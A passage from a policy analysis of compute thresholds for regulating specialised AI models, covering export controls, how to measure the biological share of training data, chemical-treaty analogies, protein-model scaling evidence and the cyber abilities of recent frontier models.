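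Any further extension would have required a formal finding by the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, published in the Federal Register, and none seems to exist. A June 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists the software with the 2023 expiry date, and the most recent amendment is from January 2022. The control has therefore almost certainly lapsed, which would make the software EAR99, the category for goods that are subject to export regulations but not on the control list. Most EAR99 goods need no licence for most buyers. The software's continued presence in the table is little evidence that the control is still in force, since the table also still lists an epoxy resin whose temporary status ended in November 2016.

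This is a discouraging precedent for an international limit on targeting models. The United States had a precise definition, an existing forum and three years, and it apparently got no agreement even on one type of software. The pandemic explains part of the failure. The Wassenaar Arrangement also works by consensus and Russia is a member, which must have made it harder to agree on an American proposal about military imagery in 2022.

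### Chips for military-intelligence models, and a Senate proposal

In guidance issued in May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that they may need a licence to supply advanced chips, or access to them, if they know that a customer will use them to train an AI model for a military-intelligence user, or for work on weapons of mass destruction, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes supplying a cloud provider in a third country that trains the model on someone else's behalf. The guidance applies existing export rules on end use to model training and sets no minimum number of operations.

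A supplier's duty depends on what it knows about the customer, much as duties under the investment rule depend on knowledge of the company. A chip maker cannot tell from a purchase order whether the chips will train a translation model for tourists or one for intercepted phone calls, and a cloud company may not be able to tell from its usage records. Suppliers therefore have to find out who the customer is and who the customer works for.

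In April 2024, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Congress did not enact the proposal. Its compute level was the same for all four fields and for general-purpose models, so it was not a domain-specific threshold. A specialised model would have been covered only if it used as much training compute as the very largest chatbots. The protein model ESM3 could have used more than ten times as much compute and still not been covered. Models had to meet both the compute test and the capability or field test, which made the proposal narrower than either test alone. The investment rule requires only one of its two tests to be met, so it covers small military models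 as well as large civilian ones.

### Why only biology has a number

All the rules that have taken effect for military, cyber and intelligence models rely on purpose, function or the user's identity. Any compute threshold they use is the general one that applies to every model. American officials have set a separate compute threshold only for biology, first at 10^23 operations and then at 10^24, and both times they tied it to a kind of data.

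None of the agencies explained this difference, but a likely reason is that biological sequences are easier to define in a rule. DNA, RNA and protein sequences are recognisable whoever uses them. Military models have no equivalent type of data. A model for finding tanks trains on photographs, and a model for attacking networks trains largely on code also used to train programming assistants. A rule based on the data would cover a great deal of civilian work, so officials ask what the model is for.

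Regulators could ask about a model's purpose because the people who have to answer want to avoid penalties, and can refuse a deal when the other side won't explain itself. They are American investors under the investment rule, and American exporters or firms handling American technology under the export rules. No one has to persuade the Chinese army to describe its models. In an agreement between rival states, only the state that trained a model would know its purpose for certain, and it would have a reason to lie.

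## When is a model trained "mainly" on one kind of data?

Protein and DNA sequences are easy to recognise, but a regulator still has to decide how much of this data a model must be trained on to count as biological. The 2023 order gave no test for "primarily". In ordinary English the word means something like "more than half", but the share of biological data in a training set can be measured in several ways, which can give very different results.

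### Half of what?

A hypothetical dataset shows how much the measures can differ. The Chinese protein model *xTrimoPGLM* was trained on 940 million distinct protein sequences, according to *Benchmarking protein language models for protein crystallization*. That is about 200 billion tokens. Suppose a developer mixes these with an equal number of scientific documents of 1,700 tokens each, the average length in the corpus that Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) assembled for *Galactica*, Meta's scientific language model. An amino acid is one letter, while an English token averages about four.

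| Way of counting | Protein share |
|---|---|
| Examples (one sequence or one document each) | 50% |
| Tokens in the dataset | 11% |
| Bytes of storage | 3% |
| Tokens processed, if training goes through the proteins five times and the text once | 38% |
| Tokens processed, if training goes through the proteins ten times and the text once | 56% |

Only the last row gives a majority, and the dataset is the same in every row.

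Tokens processed is probably the best of these measures, because the formula for training compute uses it and repeated passes over the data change a model. Taylor and colleagues ran their 106 billion tokens through Galactica about 4.25 times. Its error on text held back from training kept falling for four passes, and the largest version began to overfit (to memorise its data at the expense of general patterns) only at the start of the fifth. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) argues that a smaller model with more passes would have been better. Its rough example, 40 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion tokens, means nearly 13 passes for the same total compute. The drawback of this measure is that the share depends on how the developer ran the training, so an official could not work it out from a complete copy of the dataset alone.

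The number of tokens in a dataset also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts data into tokens. Protein models usually use one token per amino acid, but a developer can choose a tokenizer that groups several together. In the experiments in *PUMA* (2025), every model saw the same protein sequences and took the same number of training steps, but the number of tokens per sequence and the compute per step varied with the tokenizer. If the developer of the invented dataset packed three amino acids into each token, the protein share would drop from 11% to 4%. Storing the same genes as DNA would raise the token count, because three DNA letters specify one amino acid.

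Within a single model, a data type's share of compute usually matches its share of the tokens processed, because the model does about the same work on each token. But developers often pad short sequences with filler so that everything in a batch has the same length, and the chips process the filler too. *HyPLM Technical Report* (Lin, Zhou and Zhou, 2026), which describes a protein model from the Chinese company Tencent, estimates that padding would fill 42% of a typical batch when the model is in use. It also treats the token count of another protein model, AMPLIFY-350M, as an upper bound because that count includes padding. A rule would have to state whether padding around protein sequences counts as biological data.

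The answer also depends on which stage of training the regulator looks at. DPLM-650M is a protein model made by further training Meta's ESM-2 650M. Lin, Zhou and Zhou put its final stage at 3.9 × 10^20 operations, or 4.3 × 10^21 with the parent model included. Both stages used protein data, so the protein share is 100% either way. If the parent had been a chatbot, the protein share would have been 100% for the final stage but about 9% overall.

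Finally, the numerator and denominator of a compute share need to be estimated by the same method. For ESM-2 650M, the model-based formula gives 3.9 × 10^21 operations, while its developers' estimate from chip time is four times higher. The gap isn't always this large. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives two estimates for the smaller ESM2-150M, and both are around 10^21. But a company that used the formula for its protein stage and chip records for everything else could unintentionally report a protein share several times too low.

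### Galactica and the minority-data gap

Epoch AI pointed out in 2024, while the order was in force, that the word "primarily" could exempt models trained with more compute than the biology threshold. Its example was Galactica, which has 120 billion parameters and processed 450 billion tokens in training. That comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, three times the threshold, but the rule probably didn't cover the model because only a minority of its data was biological.

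Galactica's corpus held 0.6 billion tokens from UniProt, a protein database, and 0.1 billion from RefSeq, a database of reference genomes. Together they made up 0.7% of the total, so Galactica's domain compute was about 2 × 10^21 operations, nearly fifty times below the threshold. Taylor and colleagues had deliberately kept the share low, a year before the order. They used only half a million of UniProt's 227 million proteins so that the model would not lean too far towards natural sequences over natural language, and they noted that later work could relax the limit.

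Epoch AI's hypothetical model is more troubling than Galactica. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations typically processes around 10 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that all known protein sequences, about 7 billion averaging 200 amino acids each, would come to 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer could therefore include every known protein, and 86% of the training data would still be something else. The domain compute would be 1.4 × 10^24 operations, more than twice that of xTrimoPGLM-100B, but the developer would have had nothing to report because the total was below 10^26.

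Epoch AI conjectured that a general-purpose model also trained on biological data might match or exceed smaller models trained only on biology, though a general-purpose model has to spread its parameters over many subjects. The gap between the amounts of biological data and text is narrower for DNA than for proteins. The larger version of Evo 2 processed 9.3 trillion letters of DNA in training, so if a developer added that much to 10 trillion tokens of text, close to half of the training data would be DNA.

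### Data that belongs to two fields

All these shares depend on which tokens count as biological. If only sequences count, biology makes up 0.7% of Galactica's tokens. But the corpus also held about 29 billion tokens of biomedical papers and abstracts. If those count too, biology rises to 28% of the tokens, or 39% of the documents, and domain compute rises to about 9 × 10^22, just short of the threshold. Another 22 billion tokens were papers and abstracts from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine that covers many fields. If about an eighth of those tokens were biology, Galactica would have crossed the threshold.

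One reason to count scientific papers is that a paper explaining how a toxin works may help a novice more than the toxin's sequence would. But a rule that counted papers would cover any model trained on a large collection of them.

Some documents contain more than one kind of data. A UniProt entry in Galactica's corpus gives a protein's sequence together with its name, gene, organism, function and citations to the literature. The entries average about 1,100 tokens, while a typical protein is a few hundred amino acids long, so most of the "protein" data was probably English. Whether a model counts as trained mainly on protein data could therefore depend on whether one counts the whole entry or only the sequence. If Taylor and colleagues had used all 227 million UniProt proteins, the sequences alone would have made up roughly 30% of the corpus, using Epoch AI's average sequence length. The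 whole entries could have made up as much as 70%, if the rest were as heavily annotated as the ones they used.

Computer code is harder to sort because the same file can serve attack and defence. The order in the Federal Register listed finding and exploiting software flaws as a danger, but section 4.3 told the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to try out AI for finding and fixing flaws in government systems. Both jobs need much the same training data. A published repair shows where the flaw was, and security teams use working exploits to test their own networks. Suppose code makes up 10% of the training data for a model trained with 10^26 operations, and one code file in a hundred deals with security flaws. The "cyber" domain compute is then 10^25 operations if all code counts and 10^23 if only the security files do. A definition of offensive code would have to be narrower still,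 and honest reviewers could easily disagree about individual files.

Machine-generated data raises a different problem. Epoch AI's survey lists 213,000 entries in the main database of experimentally determined protein structures, compared with 772 million and 214 million in two databases of structures predicted by AI models. Lin, Zhou and Zhou used both kinds. Their model first processed 713 billion tokens of ordinary protein sequence. In a second stage of 13 billion tokens, it also learned to predict structural features of 1.6 million protein chains. That stage was under 2% of the total, but it may help explain why the model was better than the 28 others compared at predicting which distant parts of a protein touch. Structures are not sequences in the ordinary sense, as the case of ESM3 showed, so a strict count could leave out the structural data.

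A definition based on letters covers invented proteins, since a sequence made up by a model uses the same alphabet as a natural one. It fails when a specialised model writes English descriptions of proteins and a developer trains a chatbot on them, because the biological content is then ordinary text. A rule also has to specify whose compute counts. Even if it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU Act's recitals do, a developer who downloads a public database of predictions uses almost no compute, however much the database's makers used.

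### Three rules and three models

A regulator who has settled these definitions still needs a rule for combining share and compute. Here are three candidates, with 10^23 operations as the biology threshold:

- **Majority rule:** more than half the tokens processed are biological sequences, and total training compute is above 10^23.
- **Domain-compute rule:** domain compute is above 10^23, whatever the share.
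- **Any-training rule:** the model had any training on biological sequences, and its total compute, including any base model it was built on, is at least 10^25.

The three test cases are xTrimoPGLM-100B; a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations, 10% of them on biological sequences; and a small fine-tune. The fine-tune is a hypothetical model trained with 10^25 operations on no sequence data, then with 10^22 operations on proteins alone. Llama-molinst-protein-7b, which Epoch AI describes, is a real example with a much smaller base model. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on written instructions about protein structure and function.

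| Rule | Protein-only model, 6 × 10^23 | General model, 10^25 with 10% biology | Small fine-tune of a 10^25 base | Harmless work it also covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Large protein models for drugs, industrial enzymes and basic research |
| Domain compute | Covered | Covered (10^24) | Not covered (10^22) | The same, plus general chatbots with some sequences in their training data |
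| Any training | Not covered (no large base) | Covered | Covered | Any laboratory, hospital or student adapting a large open model to protein data |

The majority rule oddly excludes the general model, which did more biological training than the protein model. It also excludes the fine-tuned model, whether or not the regulator counts the base model's training. The fine-tuning alone used only protein data, but its 10^22 operations fall below the threshold. With the base model's training included, the total is well above the threshold, but the protein share is only 0.1%. An official could bring the fine-tuned model under the rule only by taking the protein share from the fine-tuning and the compute from both stages, which would be hard to defend.

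The domain-compute rule avoids the first problem, because adding unrelated text doesn't change the result. It works less well for very large models, which can reach the threshold with a very small share of domain data. The share needed to reach 10^23 operations is 1% for a model trained with 10^25 operations, 0.1% at 10^26 and 0.01% at 10^27, roughly the size of the largest runs by late 2026. A model trained with 10^26 operations and 0.7% sequence data, the same share as Galactica, would have more domain compute than xTrimoPGLM-100B. At 10^27, the developer and anyone checking would have to know the composition of the training data to about one part in ten thousand.

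Domain compute also depends on model size. The Tencent model has 652 million parameters, and training it on 726 billion tokens took 2.8 × 10^21 operations. Training a general-purpose model with 170 billion parameters on the same tokens would take about 7 × 10^23 operations. The larger model may learn more from them, but the rule assumes that it learns in proportion to the extra operations.

The any-training rule applies after training on even a single protein sequence, so it needs no estimate of share. It is the easiest of the three rules to state and the only one that covers small fine-tunes. It also affects the most people, since 10^22 operations cost about $7,000 at 2024 rental prices. A military version would cover a ministry that adapted a chatbot to its supply manuals. As a reporting threshold, the rule would need an exemption like the one in Treasury's fine-tuning note. As a cap, it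 would be unworkable because it would ban a great deal of ordinary work. It also needs a second rule to cover specialised models with no large base model, such as xTrimoPGLM-100B.

A regulator does not have to choose one rule permanently if developers report the underlying numbers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register that would record the compute used in training, retraining and post-training, along with the amount, type and provenance of the data. If developers also broke down the data by stage, officials could apply all three rules to the same file and change the thresholds later, though they would still be relying on the developers' figures.

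### How the Chemical Weapons Convention treats mixtures

The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem. It requires member states to declare industrial plants that handle certain chemicals with both peaceful and military uses, but factories often handle these chemicals in mixtures. Low concentrations generally need no declaration unless the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical pose a risk. The treaty left the percentages to its member states, which agreed on 30% for the less sensitive chemicals in 2000 and on a stricter rule for the most sensitive in 2009.

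| Category | Example | Annual quantity above which a plant must be declared | Mixtures exempt from declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 1% or less; also up to 10% if the yearly amount is under 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, other | PFIB, a toxic by-product of making fluoropolymers | 100 kg | 1% or less; also up to 10% if the yearly amount is under 1 tonne |
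| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne | 30% or less |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 30% or less |

The 2009 rule is the more useful template because it combines share and quantity. If it were applied to biology, with 10^23 operations in place of the declaration quantity, it would exempt any model with a share of 1% or less. Between 1% and 10%, it would exempt a model only if its domain compute was below ten times the threshold, or 10^24. The general model with a 10% share has exactly 10^24, so its developer would have to declare it under this rule but not under the 30% rule. Both rules would exempt Galactica and a chatbot that had picked up a few sequences from the web.

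The exemption for small shares allows more domain compute as models grow, though. A model trained with 10^27 operations and a 0.9% biology share would be exempt with 9 × 10^24 operations of domain compute, fifteen times as much as xTrimoPGLM-100B. A chemical plant can also dilute a product, but the total weight it handles is limited by what it can make and sell.

The comparison is weakest on the need to separate out the dangerous part. A dilute chemical is less dangerous partly because someone needs equipment and skill to separate it out before using it as a weapon. A user can benefit from the protein data a general-purpose model was trained on without extracting it. The surrounding text may even make the biological training easier to use, since Galactica can describe a protein's function in plain English, which a model trained only on sequences can't do. A regulator can therefore infer much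 less about danger from a low share of biological data than from a low concentration of a chemical.

A laboratory can also measure the concentration of a chemical in a sample, whereas domain share describes how a model was made, and the finished weights contain no separate portion of protein data to measure. After the convention entered into force in 1997, the member states took three years to agree on the 30% limit and twelve to agree on the stricter one. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, training compute rises about 75-fold in three years.

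## Does training compute track danger in specialised models?

Every way of counting a model's biological compute rests on the assumption that more of it makes the model more dangerous. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption for protein models, with mixed results. Extra compute usually improves these models at their training task. Once the models exceed a modest size, it often doesn't improve their predictions of what a change to a protein will do, and sometimes makes those predictions worse.

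### Two conditions

Heim and Koessler set the same two conditions for a domain threshold as for a general one. Performance in the field has to scale with compute, and the actors able to reach the threshold have to be few enough for officials to deal with them all.

The first condition holds only if more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error makes the model better at real tasks, and being better at those tasks makes it more dangerous. There is decent evidence for the first two steps in general-purpose models, but a specialised field needs its own evidence for all three.

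Heim and Koessler were unsure whether biology met either condition. Few studies had looked at how single-purpose biology tools scale, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, and data quality mattered much more for these tools than it does for chatbots. The tools also needed so little compute that many laboratories could have crossed a threshold. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold could make sense for language models trained on a lot of sequence data, such as ESM3, but they found the research on scaling similarly thin.

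### Who trains biology models, and with how much compute

In 2026, Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Its staff reviewed 72 of them by hand and used language models to extract details of the rest from published papers, so the counts are approximate. Only a small subset has a figure for training compute, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI puts much less weight on compute for biology models than for chatbots. It judges that the availability and quality of data limit biology models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. Epoch AI emphasised compute more in its 2024 report, where it wrote that protein language models had "benefited greatly" from more parameters and compute. The newer view is an informed judgement, because the database has too few compute figures to test it.

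Growth in compute also seems to have slowed. The 2024 report estimated that compute was growing eight- to tenfold a year. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a slowdown afterwards. Epoch AI estimated growth of about 3.7-fold a year for protein language models since May 2021 and 2.2-fold for specialised models, such as AlphaFold, since May 2022. The plausible ranges are wide (2.0 to 6.0 and 1.1 to 7.4), and each trend is based on fewer than 20 models. Using the top ten models at each date instead of the top four nearly doubles the estimate for specialised models.

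The growth rate determines how long a threshold stays above the largest models. If a regulator sets the threshold at ten times the compute of the largest existing model, ninefold yearly growth reaches it in about a year, 3.7-fold growth in 21 months and 2.2-fold growth in nearly three years. The slowdown could mean that developers were getting less for their money, or that they had less to spend, since universities produce most of the publicly documented models.

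On the second condition, the cost estimates disagree. At Heim and Koessler's prices, which they call optimistic, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $700,000. Epoch AI estimates that a run of that size costs in the high millions. Even on the higher figure, a run of 10^23 would cost less than a million dollars, which many companies and any defence ministry could afford. Only three biology models with published totals have crossed that threshold, so the number of reports would have been manageable. But if that is mainly because few developers see a reason to cross it, the threshold is a poor indicator of danger.

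Much of the activity is well below the 2023 threshold of 10^23 operations. About one model in five in the 2026 database (253 of 1,196) is a fine-tuned version of another model. The most common starting point is Meta's ESM-2 family, with 58 models built on it. Every version of ESM-2 took less than 10^23 operations to train, so the threshold would not have covered the family or nearly any of the models built on it.

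### Bigger models, mixed results

The argument for scaling protein models is based mainly on prediction error. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) points to studies in which error falls with scale, closely following a power law, and to steady gains across the ESM family. It adds that protein models still look undertrained well past the point at which a text model would be sufficiently trained, and concludes that further scaling could improve them substantially. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) fits curves of error against scale for three ways of splitting proteins into tokens, with six training runs for each.

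In other studies, even the error stops falling as models grow. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) found diminishing returns with model size and a plateau in training error. *ProteomeLM* describes a model that learns from all of an organism's proteins together, trained at four sizes on the same 160 million proteins. Error fell steadily up to 112 million parameters, but the version with 328 million did no better and sometimes did worse. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because the largest model had more parameters than there were proteins in its training data.

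The next link, from lower error to better performance on real tasks, is weaker still. Much of the evidence concerns fitness prediction, or estimating how well a protein still works after a mutation. The usual test is ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory experiments that measured the effects of many mutations. A model's score is how closely its ranking of the mutants matches the laboratory ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

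*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of ESM-2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 of these experiments. The version with 650 million parameters beat those with 3 billion and 15 billion. On PTEN, a heavily studied human protein, the 150-million-parameter version scored 0.55 at predicting the effect of mutations on cell growth, while the smallest and largest versions both scored below 0.3.

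Their explanation is based on how these models score a mutation, which is by comparing the probability of the mutant amino acid with that of the natural one at the same position. A very small model gives most amino acids similar probabilities, so every mutation looks harmless, while a very large model gives the natural amino acids probabilities near 1, so every mutation looks disastrous. Neither can separate the harmful mutations from the rest. Performance peaked when the model gave the natural amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3, and near that value model size made little difference.

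Two other tests gave similar results. In *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models*, performance on 94 human proteins peaked at 650 million parameters. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* reports that larger models did no better than medium-sized ones at predicting how strongly antibodies bind or how they clump, and only slightly better on heat stability. The first test is not fully independent of the work by Hou and colleagues, because it uses the same benchmark and model family.

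The main question is whether larger models fail because scale no longer helps or because they had too little training data. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* favours the second explanation. The larger ESM-2 models did not have proportionally more training data, and known scaling laws predict gains only when data and parameters grow together.

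Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested whether more training data improves these models. They trained 14 models the same way, each on a different year's edition of a large protein database, from 2011 to 2024. Scores did not rise steadily with more sequences, and they fell between the 2018 and 2021 editions even though the database had grown by a billion sequences. The best model averaged only 0.38. Adding laboratory measurements for a tenth of the mutants raised the score to 0.52, and adding them for 80% raised it to about 0.675. These two figures are probably too high, since mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and test sets, but measured data also improved scores under stricter splits. For one bacterial enzyme, a single laboratory dataset did about as well as a decade of growth in the sequence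 database.

If that pattern holds more widely, the danger may come from a modest set of experimental results that would add very little to a count of training operations. Training the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 took 3.9 × 10^21 operations by the usual formula, about one twenty-fifth of the 2023 threshold. That much computing would cost under $3,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

There is less evidence on DNA models. Evo and Evo 2 are near the bottom of the ProteinGym leaderboard despite training on a huge amount of genetic sequence, according to *protein lms* (arogozhnikov, 2026), a blog post that summarises work by Pascal Notin, a leading author of the benchmark. ProteinGym tests protein fitness, though, and the Evo models may do much better on tasks that involve whole genomes.

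Fitness prediction is also only one ability. Hou and colleagues accept that scale has helped with predicting protein structure, and Epoch AI noted in 2024 that xTrimoPGLM-100B beat smaller models on most of its benchmarks. A defender of the 10^23 threshold could fairly argue that the abilities that matter for weapons may be the ones that improve with scale. Few people have checked, as only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database come with any test of dangerous abilities, and most of those models are large general-purpose chatbots. The evidence gives a regulator little reason to set the threshold at 10^23 rather than a hundred times lower or higher, though it doesn't show that large biology models are safe.

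### Gupta and Reddie's case against compute

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab extend the objection beyond biology. They argue that US policy wrongly treats the danger from AI as rising with the compute used to train large language models. Officials chose compute because they could count it, and it gradually replaced the harm it was meant to measure.

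They first argue that the threshold is in the wrong place. They point to small targeting models in use in Ukraine, and argue that what matters in war is whether AI lets one side destroy expensive equipment cheaply. A small model that makes a cheap drone more likely to hit its target can matter more than a far larger chatbot. They also cite DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, two Chinese language models trained on chips that complied with US export controls. This is weaker support, since both are large models that needed large training runs. It suggests that developers can train large models despite limits on individual chips, which is a different problem from training compute being a bad measure.

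Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute limits are politically fragile. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that used compute to control exports of chips and model weights. Four months later it said it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that because nobody had defined the harm the rules were meant to prevent, officials could relax them without showing that it had become less likely.

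One proposal starts from a definition of weaponisation that ignores compute. An AI system counts as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to produce certain effects, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to produce them, whatever its developer intended. The effects are physical, digital or psychological harm, a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict, or material help towards either. The approach comes from the law of armed conflict, under which states must review whether the use of a new weapon would be lawful.

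The definition's main attraction is that it covers small military models, but its boundaries are harder to pin down. Gupta and Reddie exclude a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets, but include systems that need only a "trivial modification". Two governments would argue about whether a week of fine-tuning is trivial or substantial. "Material help" is also broad enough to include a capable general-purpose chatbot. The legal model gives outsiders little information, because each state carries out its own weapons reviews and need not publish them.

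To apply the definition, Gupta and Reddie want the US government to run "live" benchmarks, meaning tests that it repeats as technology changes. Each benchmark would specify the data, the scoring, the operating conditions and the hardware. A cyber test would measure how often and how quickly a system produced a working attack in a sealed environment. They want to test what a system can do because existing tests mostly measure what it knows, and a model can answer questions about a weapon without being able to design one.

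The proposed programme would work roughly like this:

1. Chip makers seeking export licences give evaluators limited access to new hardware, and companies with large proprietary datasets provide a representative part of them.
2. Academics and other trusted researchers build the best systems they can from these resources.
3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency, designs the tests. They run on a secure, isolated section of the National AI Research Resource, a government computing facility for researchers.
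4. If a dangerous task turns out to be possible on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department has to update its thresholds immediately.

This helps in dealing with a rival state because the evaluators measure what anyone could build with a given amount of data and computing power, so they don't need the rival's model. But the programme would deliberately produce dangerous systems, and an adversary would learn from its results which methods work with little data and computing power. Gupta and Reddie would withhold some details for security, but a change in a published threshold would itself reveal some information.

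Step 4 also shows that they would keep thresholds as "downstream instruments" that officials set from test results. They object to choosing the number first and assuming that danger lies above it.

### What a first filter can do

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure. They answer critics by treating a threshold as only a first filter, after which tests of a model's abilities determine what the developer has to do. Regulators in other fields use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk in detail only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

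A compute figure is available before training starts, and it also makes up for weaknesses in capability tests. Results can vary considerably with how the model is prompted, failing to find an ability doesn't prove that it is absent, and a developer may have reasons to want a low score.

The two-stage filter is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, because the second stage releases them. It doesn't catch a dangerous model below the threshold, which never reaches the second stage. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and leave them partly to other kinds of regulation. That is reasonable for general-purpose models, because the most capable tend to be the largest. In a specialised field, a medium-sized model may be the best at the task, so the filter can miss the models it was meant to find.

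One remedy is to add a second filter that doesn't depend on compute. Treasury's investment rule does this with a purpose test that applies to military models of any size. Another is to lower the compute threshold until it covers the useful models. For protein models, the threshold would be about 10^21 operations, which would cost a few hundred dollars at Heim and Koessler's prices. The second condition would then fail because almost any laboratory could reach that threshold.

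### Better algorithms

Better training methods make any fixed threshold less accurate over time, and in biology they can greatly reduce the compute needed. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a model that a group at the biotechnology company Genentech trained in one day on a single chip. It predicted fitness about as well as a 3-billion-parameter ESM model that had used more than 15,000 times as many chip-hours. If the chip was an A100, the run took at most 2.7 × 10^19 operations, less than a three-thousandth of the 2023 biology threshold. The comparison with ESM exaggerates the progress, though. Hou and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 is past the best size for this task, so part of the reduction probably came from avoiding an oversized model.

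Heim and Koessler note that lowering the threshold as algorithms improve keeps it tied to the same level of ability but brings in more small developers. Leaving it alone or raising it, they say, keeps the number of developers covered manageable but lets more capable models through. If algorithms for biological models had improved as fast as researchers estimate those for language models have, the 10^23 threshold of October 2023 would have had to fall below 10^22 by October 2026 to stay tied to the same level of ability. Chips also get cheaper, with performance per dollar doubling about every two years, which puts more laboratories above any fixed threshold.

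A regulator could instead count effective compute, which is the number of operations used multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference model. A run of 10^23 operations with methods four times as efficient as the reference model's would count as 4 × 10^23. Heim and Koessler advise against using this measure in regulation. Officials would have to agree on a reference model and a test of performance, they could apply the measure only after training, and checking it could expose a developer's trade secrets. The risk of exposing secrets would probably rule it out between rival armies.

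### Compute spent at use

Developers can also improve results by using more compute after training. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. An agent works through a task in a series of actions, often using other software. A count of training operations leaves out this extra compute because it is used each time someone runs the model.

Running a model takes little compute compared with training it. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 170 billion parameters needs about 3.4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning first, the total is about 3.4 × 10^16. If the user runs it a thousand times and keeps the best result, the total is 3.4 × 10^19, or about 30 hours on one A100 at full speed. These runs don't add to the model's training compute, and a single chip is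 below any cluster threshold of the kind in the 2023 order.

Teaching a model to reason uses training compute, but mostly after pre-training, and Heim and Koessler would not count compute used at that stage. In 2024 they did not expect improvements made after pre-training to let a model skip several generations of scaling, and they suggested that regulators allow for them by setting thresholds about ten times lower. By 2026, Treasury was citing methods applied after pre-training as a reason to drop its compute thresholds.

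Agents cause a further problem for domain thresholds because they combine models. Epoch AI's 2026 database has a category for research agents that can operate specialised biology tools, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that coding agents have matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. Connecting a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations to a protein model trained with 9 × 10^22 requires no new training. The 2023 order would not have required a report on either model, however capable the two were together.

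## Could a compute threshold limit cyber-offence models?

A compute threshold could single out cyber-offence models only if their skill came from training that an official could identify and measure. The strongest hacking models of 2026 are general-purpose models, and their developers mostly attribute their hacking skill to better coding and reasoning. Some smaller models are trained on security text, but that part of their training can take hundreds of times less compute than the 2023 biology threshold of 10^23 operations.

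### Where the skill comes from

Attacking software usually takes two skills, finding a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use) and developing an exploit (a working way to use it). In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and decided against a general release largely because the model was so good at both. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to companies defending important software, and attributes the model's cyber ability to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", meaning skill at writing and running software over many steps with little supervision. In an accompanying technical post, Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for these cyber abilities.

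Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's training and tests, lists the training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but gives no quantities or breakdown by subject. A large web crawl will contain security research and repaired software flaws, so the model must have learned from some security data. One news article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, says Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, a stronger claim than Anthropic's own.

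OpenAI gave a different account of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the first model the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It solved 77.6% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. Its predecessors GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex each solved about 67%. The direct training may explain the gain, but the new model also did much better on general tests of operating a computer. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the security training can't be isolated from these scores.

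OpenAI has published less about the training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" together. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data only as "diverse datasets" and says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. It does not say whether any of those tasks involved hacking.

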